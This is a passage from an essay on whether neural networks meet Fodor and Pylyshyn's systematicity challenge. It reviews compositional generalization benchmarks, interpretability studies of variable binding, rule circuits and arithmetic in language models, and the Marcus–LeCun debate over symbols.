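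In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) retested the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They kept the study examples from the language that people had learned and generated 100 new phrases. The network translated 51 of them correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none. It also did worse with certain colours. On one phrase it was right 62% of the time if the new word stood for green but 16% if it stood for yellow, which should make no difference to a system that follows rules.

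Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested rules of new lengths. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to produce it just once, which amounts to copying it. Marcus's argument about training spaces might account for the first failure, because no training answer had a ninth circle, but it does not account for the second, since single circles were common. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles. It could not reliably learn such rules afterwards, although it had practised with three and five circles, and Marcus's argument does not easily account for this either.

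Nobody has tested people on these new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. That is hard to doubt for repeating something four times, but less certain for the longer phrases, since people made mistakes on almost a fifth of the original items.

The critics also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, which systematic behaviour alone does not provide. The critics admit that a symbolic grammar can be unsystematic too, but only if it adds a distinction between classes of nouns, so they argue that symbol systems, unlike networks, are systematic by default. This answer is reasonable if minds tend towards the simplest grammar. Lake and Baroni suggest instead that people become systematic through practice. They point out that children's ability to combine operations seems to change between infancy and preschool, and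 that mathematics and logic take years of schooling. They acknowledge that their training procedure does not model childhood, but it shows that practice can produce systematic behaviour in a network with no added symbolic machinery.

A change in training took an ordinary transformer from almost complete failure to almost complete success on "jump", so the claim that neural networks cannot generalize systematically is too strong. A weaker claim still holds, that the skill extends little beyond the kinds of task the network has practised. Lake and Baroni say much the same about their own method.

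### Colours, shapes and varied data

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether more data alone would solve this problem for image networks. They trained networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, while withholding some combinations. For example, a network might be trained on red squares, red circles and blue circles, then tested on a blue square.

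When each property had three values and the training pictures showed each value with two of its three possible partners, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations. Accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on the others, although in each set of pictures it fell by only 3 to 17% for at least one property. Showing more of the possible combinations closed the gap, as did increasing the number of colours or shapes, but providing up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations did not. Once the training set covered more than three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% for most sets of pictures.

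The researchers also looked at how the networks encoded what they saw. In those that generalized well, the pattern of activation for an object was close to the sum of one pattern for its colour and another for its shape. This makes it possible to work out the code for an unseen object:

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

Subtracting the red circle cancels "red" and "circle", which leaves "blue" and "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that if the codes add up exactly like this, and the patterns for different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to recognise all the others. So a network that already has the right kind of code needs very few combinations, but in these experiments networks needed a great many to acquire that code.

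Difficulty with new combinations is a serious practical limit, because the number of combinations multiplies with every added property. Two properties with ten values each have 100 combinations, and six have a million. Even LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of phrases as simple as "melted apple". Large networks trained on such collections were better at identifying properties in new combinations than networks trained from scratch. The best were right more than 90% of the time for some properties, but none was that accurate for every property.

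*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which larger models and more data led to generalization when the training tasks covered enough of the possibilities. It also cites work in which coverage alone was not enough.

### Splitting a problem into familiar pieces

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave SCAN's length split to a version of GPT-3 trained on code. They put only a few examples in the prompt and did not train the model on SCAN. It got 16.7% right with plain examples and 16.2% with examples that spelled out the reasoning.

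They then divided the work into two stages. In the first, eight examples showed the model how to break a command into shorter ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice", broken into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". In the second stage, the model translated these pieces in order, using 14 more examples and its own earlier answers. Its score rose to 99.7%, and it did about as well on the other splits. In one of its 13 mistakes, it tripled a sequence of four repetitions and got nine instead of 12.

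| System | Random | Length | "Jump" | "Around right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent networks (Lake and Baroni) | 99.8% | 20.8% | 1.2% | – |
| Better-tuned recurrent networks (Baroni) | 100% | – | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Convolutional network (Baroni) | 100% | – | 69.2% | 56.7% |
| Transformer, ordinary training (Lake and Baroni) | 100% | – | 0.7% | 48.9% |
| Transformer, meta-learning (Lake and Baroni) | 99.98% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.96% |
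| GPT-3 with two-stage prompts (Zhou and colleagues) | about 99.7% | 99.7% | about 99.7% | about 99.7% |

The model probably did not memorise the answers, since it failed with the simpler prompts. But Zhou and colleagues had chosen examples that covered the meaning of every SCAN command, and had shown the model how to break commands down. The model had also learned what "twice" means from ordinary English. The result shows that a network can carry out a compositional procedure very reliably when someone supplies it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports strong scores on tests of this type for many transformer-based models, so SCAN was no longer hard enough to separate the two sides.

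Newer tests give the model less of the procedure. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles in which an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a neighbouring object each trigger a change, such as a rotation or a step to the right. The examples showed single changes and pairs of changes, and the model then had to apply all three at once. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini solved fewer than 3% of the puzzles. When the examples showed the full combination, they solved 22%, 30% and 64%. Much of their difficulty was therefore in combining the changes.

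A network with 5.7 million weights, trained by Lake and Baroni's method, solved 78% of the puzzles. It had practised on many similar puzzles, though not on the combinations in the test. A language model with eight billion weights went from under 1% to 78% after brief extra training on each puzzle's own examples. The weak results are poor evidence about current systems, because they come from models that are now well out of date, o3-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra has succeeded on the related puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. *DecompSR* (2025) also found that the language models of its time largely struggled to generalize systematically in multi-step spatial problems.

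Most of these tests also leave out two difficulties of recombination outside the laboratory: the effect of one part can depend on the others, and the solver may have to work out which parts to use. In SCAN, "jump" means the same thing whatever comes before it, and the command states which actions to perform and in what order. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces a puzzle called TranSGrid that includes both difficulties. The network is given a six-by-six board of digits and a target board, and must find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. Moves shift or swap whole rows and columns or rotate small blocks, so a later move can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one.

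Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million boards. The largest solved 79.6% of new boards of the usual kind, but only 55.3% of boards on which moves were designed to interact and 15.8% of the hardest of these. The gap remained even when the solutions were no longer than those in training. It nearly disappeared when the researchers limited the interactions between moves or gave the network every move but the last. A high score on a test like SCAN is therefore weak evidence that a network can find a new combination on its own. But size helped a good deal. The smallest network solved only 16.1% of the interacting boards, and even the largest was tiny by the standards of current language models.

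The most promising results for large models come from letting them split up problems themselves. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, still describe current language models as unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They place a model inside a program that keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model and combines the answers. Each copy gets a short, familiar task even when the whole problem is new.

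This system trained only on short problems but did well on problems two to 64 times longer. The same model without the program often scored higher in training, but less of its improvement carried over to the long problems. What the system learned also transferred between subjects, for example from finding texts in a similar style to finding similar mathematics problems. In 2022, people had to show the model how to take a command apart, but this system learned to do so by trial and error. However, it recombines the pieces using ordinary code, which has the variables and loops that the critics said networks lack.

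## Do trained language models contain variables and rules?

Some trained language models contain mechanisms that work much like variables, but models also do arithmetic by combining many partial rules. Researchers learned this by looking inside the networks, because a test score does not show how a network reached its answers. Anyone with a copy of a network can record and change its activations.

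These models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from some positions to others, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately.

### Copying activations between runs

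A researcher can train a simple classifier to read a country's name from a model's activations. This shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might never use it. Causal patching tests whether it does by copying an activation from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used patching to study how models remember which facts belong together. In their main task, the text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. A typical experiment has four steps:

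1. Run the model on this text and record its activations.
2. Run it on a second text, which has, say, Peru where the first has France.
3. Go back to the first run and replace the activations at "France" with those from "Peru", leaving everything else as it was.
4. Ask where Alice and Bob live.

If the activations at "France" hold Alice's country, the model should now place her in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern in LLaMA-30B, an early model from Meta. The specific prediction matters because replacing activations at random can easily break a model without revealing anything about how it works.

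To test whether the model matched people to countries by their positions in the text, Feng and Steinhardt changed the codes that mark position, so that the two people's activations in effect traded places. The answers hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the model adds one tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activations for both Alice and France, and another to those for Bob and Thailand. To answer, it finds the country with the same tag as the person.

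They tested this by calculating the average difference between the two tags and using it to swap the tags on the countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

The tags also work across tasks, though less well. In a version with three people, where guessing would give 33%, the model got 88% right with tags estimated from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from a task with longer descriptions. Larger models used the tags more reliably, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound facts in another way.

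*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how retrieval by a pair's place in the order (first pair, second pair and so on) fails as a text introduces more pairs, and proposes that models also use two other methods. One looks for the pair containing the word in the question, and the other follows a pointer directly to the answer. A computer program would normally need only one way to look up a variable.

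### An ABA rule inside Llama

Applying a rule requires more than binding IDs, which keep facts apart. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the other mechanisms, using the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to infants. They gave Llama-3.1 70B two complete examples of a pattern and the first two items of a third. The items were random tokens from the model's vocabulary, so the model could not rely on which tokens usually go together. It completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

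One of their sequences is "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest", "ks ixe", and the correct next token is "ks". Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds it in three stages:

1. **Symbol abstraction.** In early layers, attention heads compare the last token of each complete example with the tokens before it. The second "iac" matches the first token of its example, and so does the second "ptest". The heads pass on where the match was, not which token matched, so both positions now carry the same information, "A".
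2. **Symbolic induction.** In middle layers, heads at the end of the sequence draw on the third position of each complete example. They find an A in both and predict that the next item is also an A.
3. **Retrieval.** In later layers, other heads use A as a pointer. In the unfinished example, A is "ks", so the model outputs "ks".

They tested each stage by patching activations into this run from a second one:

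| Stage | Sequence in the second run | Its correct answer | Activations copied from | Predicted answer after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks | Third token of each complete example | ixe |
| Induction | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks | End of the sequence | ixe |
| Retrieval | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks | ixe | End of the sequence | ixe |

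In the test of abstraction, both runs have "iac" and "ptest" at the positions being copied, and the correct answer to both is "ks". If the activations at those positions held only the tokens, patching them from the second run into the first would change nothing. But the tokens play the role of B in the second run, so if the activations hold that role, the model should start to treat the sequence as ABB and favour "ixe", which it did. The effect appeared in early layers for abstraction, middle layers for induction and later layers for retrieval, which is the order in which the three stages must occur.

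The attention patterns also fit. In ABA sequences, the abstraction heads at the third token attended mostly to the first token, and in ABB sequences to the second. Yang and colleagues then switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects in the patching tests. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they chose heads at random, they had to switch off nearly all of them to get the same result.

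The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still carry some information about the particular tokens, unlike variables in a computer program. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely approximates the three stages than implements them exactly. But part of each output seems independent of the tokens. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set.

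Yang and colleagues repeated the patching tests on 12 other models. Those from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were nearly perfect at the task when given ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four versions of GPT-2 did poorly and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads. This makes it more likely that the heads explain the ability, although the newer models differ from GPT-2 in many other ways.

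Models can have this machinery before they can use it well. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples in the prompt. With one example, accuracy was 17%, but it rose to 88% when Wessel patched in activations from runs with more examples. With no examples, nothing in the prompt indicates which rule to follow, yet patching raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, another version of the same work, adds that patches to the induction stage work even between prompts that have no tokens in common. The patch therefore supplies, at least in part, the rule itself, and the examples seem to switch on a mechanism the model acquired in training.

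### How networks come to use variables

Llama's training data is too large and varied to show where these mechanisms come from, so other researchers have trained small networks on tasks they designed. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Härmä, 2025) reports that even a two-layer transformer can learn an abstract pattern and complete it correctly.

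Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a transformer through training on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and a last line that names the variable whose value the transformer must give. For example, if a program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, finding that w is 2 takes three steps. The programs require up to four steps, and they also contain chains of assignments that don't help find the answer.

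The network learned in three phases. At first it only learned to answer with a digit, and got about 12% right. Then accuracy jumped to 56%, because the network learned to pick the number on the first line or, failing that, the second. Long chains often start on one of those lines. In the last phase accuracy rose to 99%, and it eventually exceeded 99.9% on programs not in the training set.

To see what had changed, Wu and colleagues altered the digit at the start of a chain and patched in the resulting activations at different places. In the program b = 8, q = b, z = q, information about the 8 moved along the chain from line to line as it passed through the layers. They also found that the network stored digits and variable names in separate parts of the residual stream. Changing only the part for digits had the predicted effect 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the part for names.

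When the answer was on the first line, the network still mostly took the number directly from there, and it followed the chain only when this shortcut would have failed. The account is also incomplete, because in programs with four-step chains, patching could not trace the number past the second step. The test programs used the same 26 letters and the same chain lengths as the training programs, so the study doesn't show whether the network could follow a fifth step.

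Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what makes a network acquire variables in the first place. They trained networks on ABA and ABB sequences with one complete example and one unfinished one. To measure how far a network relied on an abstract role, they averaged its activations at the third token over many ABA sequences, and did the same for ABB. They then took a new ABA sequence and changed the activation at that position in every layer:

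new activation = old activation − ABA average + ABB average

For ABB sequences, they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of sequences for which the network then gives the answer that is correct under the other rule. A high flip rate means that the network stores the role independently of the tokens and uses it to answer.

The flip rate rose with the variety of the training data:

| What Li and Webb varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
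|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training sequences | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The first row is the least surprising, because networks trained on so few sequences memorised them and failed on new ones. The last row is more informative. Every token appeared only as A or only as B in training, so a network could solve the task by learning which tokens belonged to which role. It got nearly everything right on sequences of the same kind, but without the abstract code. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained this way on 100 tokens failed, while those trained on much larger vocabularies still applied the rule.

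So a network can do very well on new sequences with or without anything like a variable, and an ordinary test would not show which. Networks trained on 50 or 100 tokens first solved the task statistically, and their flip rate rose sharply only with further training, long after their accuracy had stopped improving. A much smaller network skipped that stage. It took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did, perhaps because it was too small for the statistical solution.

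The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. They then trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, and it reached 100% in all five runs. With 10,000 tokens, it answered perfectly when every token appeared in a role it had never had in training.

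This comes close to what Marcus argued such networks could not learn. His proof does not apply here, however, because Li and Webb's perceptron gives each token the same learned code wherever it appears and reuses that code for its output. All of Li and Webb's networks share token codes this way, so their conclusion that variety in the data matters more than design applies only to networks that do the same.

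Li and Webb's small transformers have abstraction heads, as Llama does, but lack the heads that Llama uses for induction and retrieval. Instead, they store the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream. For one of the rules, later layers in effect rotate these parts so that the right token ends up where the output layer reads it. How the perceptron applies the rule is unknown. When Li and Webb trained networks to link people to attributes, as in Feng and Steinhardt's task, variety had much the same effect, and perceptrons again did as well as transformers. But nobody has yet shown that variety also produced the heads in Llama.

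### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is an obvious place to look for rules, because column-by-column addition works for any two numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found no such method in the four models they tested, including Llama3-8B. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together usually favour the right answer.

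One hidden unit in Llama3-8B is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and it raises the probability of every number in that range. Other units respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, a particular last digit or two equal numbers. No single pattern is enough to identify the answer, but the correct answer, 158, fits many of them and so gets the most total support.

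About 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the model's correct answers, and 91% of these units fitted a pattern that the researchers could describe. Switching off all the units for one pattern reduced accuracy on the sums that pattern applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model could still solve some of these sums because other patterns also supported the right answer. It made mistakes because the relevant units gave the correct number too little support, not because it lacked such units.

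Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at different points in its training. The model relied mainly on the heuristics for arithmetic from early on, and further training refined them. Unlike the network that learned to trace chains of variables, Pythia never switched to a general method.

The result may depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama3-8B uses a single token for any number up to 1,000, so its input does not contain the separate digits that column addition needs. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that use one token per digit might work differently.

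In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, writing out the answer digit by digit. They found that the model keeps track of each column's sum and the carry, as a schoolchild would, but it seems to represent the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Measured in hundreds, these are 1.4 and 0.11, which add up to 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1 into the hundreds column.

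If the true value is 1.51, a slightly wrong estimate still rounds down to 1, but if it is 1.99, a small error can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. The model's mistakes were concentrated near such thresholds and were typically off by one. When the model wrote the wrong digit, the correct one could often still be read from its activations. Wen and colleagues used this to improve its accuracy by checking the column sum and the carry against each other. They call the representation "not purely symbolic", which is fair, since a program that carries whole numbers cannot make this kind of mistake. But the representation is still much closer to the school method than a bag of heuristics is.

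Even the heuristics are more general than they first appear. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on the same calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code. A small set of units carried out much of the calculation in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these units' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The successful run had used the same numbers, so the copied activations already favoured the right answer. The repair therefore doesn't show how the model found that answer, but it does show that the same units can produce it in different formats.

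*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that some studies find heuristics while others find more orderly mechanisms that handle digits separately, and that no explanation yet unifies them. Both findings might be right, since the studies used different models and different sums. The studies mostly concern answers that a model gives without writing out intermediate steps or running code.

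### From toy tasks to general reasoning

A sceptic could accept all the evidence from ABA and ABB sequences and still doubt that it shows much about reasoning. The task only requires a model to identify which of two earlier items matches a third. Harder problems require it to work out which relations matter, keep track of many variables and apply one rule to the result of another. Yang and colleagues themselves call the task relatively simple, but they defend it as a pure case of abstraction because the tokens are random, so a model can use only the abstract pattern.

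They also tested two harder kinds of problem, one using strings of letters that move forwards or backwards through the alphabet and the other using pairs of words with the same or opposite meanings. Patching revealed the same three stages in both. The heads that mattered for letter strings overlapped a good deal with those for ABA and ABB, but the heads for word meanings mostly did not. The model seems to repeat one strategy with partly different components, whereas a conventional program would call the same routine each time. This is better evidence than a single toy task, though both kinds of problem only require finding one relation in the examples and applying it once.

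*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports symbolic structure in a wide range of models. It finds that their activations, after a linear transformation that mixes the numbers in a fixed way, can be described as Smolensky's tensor products, the grids that bind "John" to "lover". Nobody designed the networks to represent information this way. The match is only approximate, as it was for Llama's variables.

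These results may not extend to current systems, for two reasons. Researchers often analyse only the problems that a model gets right, so they learn more about how it succeeds than about why it fails. They also need access to the activations, so they work with models that anyone can download, most of which have between one and 70 billion weights. None of these studies looked inside the strongest models of 2026 or traced a long piece of reasoning from start to finish.

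## If a network learns to use symbols, were the critics right?

Both sides can cite the mechanisms that researchers have found in Llama and similar models as evidence. Critics said that a network could be systematic by implementing a symbol system, and a model that binds values to roles seems to do something similar. But nobody built those roles in, and many connectionists expected training to produce whatever structure a task required. Whether the critics were right depends on what they claimed and on how closely the inside of a trained network resembles a symbol system.

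### Two ways to lose

Fodor's co-author McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux* (2009), presents the critics' case as a dilemma. A connectionist theory is inadequate if it cannot explain why thought is systematic, and if it explains this by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to the language of thought. Implementational connectionists, who regard the network as hardware, can accept the second outcome. Eliminative connectionists need a network that is systematic without containing a symbol system. McClelland and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2010 that symbolic theories are "occasionally useful but often misleading".

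A network's good behaviour alone does not show whether the critics were right. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with two names and one verb, and so only four sentences. The simplest way for a mind to store it is probably as a list, and a mind with the full list would make no mistakes. But if every speaker knew all four sentences, the list would not explain why nobody knows just three. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that only a symbol system was known to produce such completeness throughout a mind, so a network that achieved it must have implemented one.

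*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) objects that this argument shows only that a successful network could have learned to implement a symbol system, not that it must have. The network might have found another solution. Critics could avoid the objection by defining a symbol system as anything that behaves systematically. Every successful network would then count as an implementation, but the theory would only redescribe the behaviour, and cognitive scientists had rejected behaviourism because they wanted explanations.

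An implementation can also be worth studying. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) grants that if language models write well because they have come to implement grammatical structure, their success confirms decades of work on syntax. But there is more than one kind of compositionality, and a trained network can help show which kind is at work and how a learner might acquire it.

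### Symbols as an approximation

In 1988, Smolensky proposed a middle view, that symbolic descriptions are only approximately true of networks. In one of his examples, subtracting a network's pattern for "can without coffee" from its pattern for "can with coffee" leaves a pattern that represents coffee. Using "man" or "tree" instead of "can" leaves a different pattern for coffee, though the patterns share a family resemblance.

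Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this could not explain reasoning. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something slightly different each time, it is hard to see why the conclusion follows. Each version being transitive is not enough, because "furrier than" is transitive too, and nothing follows from turtles being slower than rabbits and rabbits being furrier than Ferraris.

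The critics were right that approximate symbols cannot guarantee a valid inference. But a network might not need a guarantee if the approximation is close enough. Its mistakes should then cluster where small deviations matter. Qwen3-4B's mistakes in addition fit this pattern, since they cluster where a carry is close to a threshold.

The best evidence for the middle view comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Thomas McCoy, Smolensky and two colleagues. They approximated the activations of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, as a sum of patterns, each representing a word bound to a role, and then edited individual parts of the sum. For "The spy helped the clever poet", they subtracted the pattern for "clever" attached to the object and added the one for "clever" attached to the subject. If the description is right, GPT-OSS should respond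 as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model responded as predicted 90.3% of the time on average.

McCoy and colleagues argue that a true symbol system would have come closer to 100%. The shortfall might instead reflect errors in their description of the model, but another of their results is harder to explain that way. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activations at the full stop. It was 71% accurate on real activations from the middle of GPT-OSS and 96% accurate on the idealised versions from the symbolic description, although it had trained only on the real ones. The researchers conclude that the symbolic structure is present in the model but blurred. However, the blur could also be other information stored in the same place, in which case the underlying symbols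 might be exact.

Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy, use symbols to help explain a neural network without assuming that the network contains any. They borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who pointed out that one can explain a bird's flight by aerodynamics or by its feathers and muscles. Logic and grammar describe the problem, as aerodynamics does for flight, and the network that approximates the solution is like the feathers and muscles. McCoy's later results suggest that symbols also help describe how the network approximates the solution.

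### What to look for inside a network

These views lead to different expectations about a network that succeeds:

| Question | If it implements a symbol system | If it approximates one | If it uses no symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it store roles apart from values? | Yes | Largely | No, each pairing has its own code |
| Do its operations ignore content? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Does it succeed with any value? | Yes | With most, but better with some | Only with values like those in training |
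| Does it follow the rule exactly? | Yes, apart from slips | Nearly | Only where its training happens to match the rule |

McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks store roles separately by fitting their description to examples that left out certain pairings, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, and then using it to predict activations for sentences that contained those pairings. This can work only if the network builds "scientist as subject" from a code for the word and a code for the role. If every pairing had its own unrelated code, one could only guess which missing word belonged in which missing role, and with three new pairings the guess would be right one time in six. The predictions were clearly more accurate than guessing for almost all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS when it did arithmetic.

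Separate roles do not ensure that a network can handle new combinations, because the networks had been trained on the pairings that the researchers left out. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that learned a list of numbers for each word. Its code for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", came out close to its code for "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, word2vec would have had no sensible code for it.

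The evidence is mixed on whether a network's mechanisms work independently of content. Griffiths and colleagues cite attention heads that copy earlier text largely regardless of what the text is. They also cite a mechanism that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but it breaks after small changes to the sentence's structure. The parts seem to be more general than the larger mechanisms they make up.

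Whether a network can handle any value depends heavily on its training. Li and Webb's perceptron passed this test, but Lake and Baroni's network had trouble with yellow. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network's average accuracy on the same phrase rose from 46% to 64% when they shuffled the study examples, although the order of the examples doesn't affect the correct answer.

Exactness is the weakest of these tests, because people make slips too, and so would a symbol system running on unreliable hardware. The kind of mistakes a network makes is more informative than how many it makes. A symbol system short of memory should do worse on long phrases, but whether a phrase contains the word "yellow" should make no difference. On present evidence, the middle view fits the networks researchers have examined better than either extreme.

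### Activations, text and tools

These tests all concern a network's activations, but a language model can also use symbols in the text it writes or in an outside tool. Suppose someone asks a model for 386 × 47. If the model answers at once, any symbols it uses must be in its activations. If it first writes down 386 × 7 = 2,702 and 386 × 40 = 15,440, it has written symbols that it can read again before adding them. If it writes a line of Python, the computer that runs it does the multiplication by conventional symbol manipulation, and the network has only chosen what to calculate.

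Fodor's language of thought is supposed to be inside the mind, so a model that succeeds only by writing down its steps is not evidence that its activations contain one. Its success might still show that reasoning needs symbols of some kind. *Language and Thought* (2025) takes this position. It argues that language models vindicate connectionist ideas about how a machine should compute, but also show the importance of one symbolic system, natural language, which makes general reasoning computationally feasible. If so, critics would be right that reasoning depends on symbols but wrong that the underlying machine has to be symbolic.

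### The exchange in Noema

In 2022, the magazine Noema published a dispute about whether it matters where a network's symbols come from. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Jacob Browning, a philosopher working at New York University, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. The open question, they said, was whether engineers had to build this ability in or a network could learn it. They thought a network could learn it, and suggested that people had too. On their account, words, maps and rituals began as inventions for coordinating with others. They held that deep learning needed to produce the right symbol-using behaviour, whatever was going on inside the machine.

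Browning and LeCun acknowledged that the systems of the time were unreliable. The image generator DALL-E could produce a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher in glasses and a tropical shirt. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes made the beagle pink or put the harness on the squirrel. Browning and LeCun thought researchers could overcome this problem. Critics had declared neural networks stuck several times since the 1960s, and each time researchers had found a way to make progress.

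They also objected on technical grounds to hybrids, which they defined as networks with a non-differentiable symbolic module. Gradient descent relies on small changes having gradual effects, but a strict rule switches abruptly from one answer to another, so a network cannot easily learn through it.

Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, replied that they had confused how a system develops with how it works afterwards. He argued that a system that uses both a neural network and symbols is a hybrid, whether the symbols were built in or learned. He denied ever claiming that symbol manipulation could not be learned, and pointed out that his 2001 book had considered the possibility and called it unlikely. He also called their essay a monumental concession. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had called for operations on large vectors to replace the rule-based manipulation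 of symbolic expressions.

Marcus is right that the origin of an ability and its mechanism are separate questions. But his definition of a hybrid is so broad that it would include an ordinary transformer that had learned to bind variables from text. Such a transformer would support his theory of what reasoning requires but undermine his advice to engineers, who would not need to add anything to deep learning to get this ability. The concession was also less complete than it seemed. Scientific American later reported that LeCun had called neurosymbolic approaches, which combine networks with symbolic methods, "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

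### Could anything count against the critique?

No result can count against the critics if a network's failures show that it lacks symbols and its successes show that it has hidden ones. Marcus has sometimes invited this charge. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he claims "massive vindication" from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with its language models. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line file of conventional code with 486 branch points, which he considers classical symbolic AI. This is evidence that good products combine networks with ordinary programs, but it is little evidence of whether a network can learn to bind variables, which was the subject of his 2001 book.

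The best reply to the charge is in Marcus's Noema essay, which sorts systems by how they get their symbols. Programming languages have symbol manipulation built in. Some learning systems might lack it at first but acquire it with suitable training, and others could never fully acquire it. Marcus placed the deep learning systems of 2022, with some caveats, in the last group. This claim can be tested, and the variables that networks have since learned contradict it for simple rules. He could still say that the ability is not reliable or complete enough, but he would need to specify in advance how reliable it has to be.

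The claim that success requires hidden symbols is also testable, and in its strongest form it is false. Llama3-8B, with its bag of heuristics, and Li and Webb's networks without an abstract code for roles both did well on familiar kinds of problem. But the Li and Webb networks trained on few tokens failed when the roles were reversed. This suggests a narrower claim that critics could defend, that a network which applies a rule to any value must contain something that works like a variable. Finding a network that generalized this widely without one would refute the claim. But the claim is about what networks have to learn, and does not imply a limit on what deep learning can achieve.

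### A harder challenge

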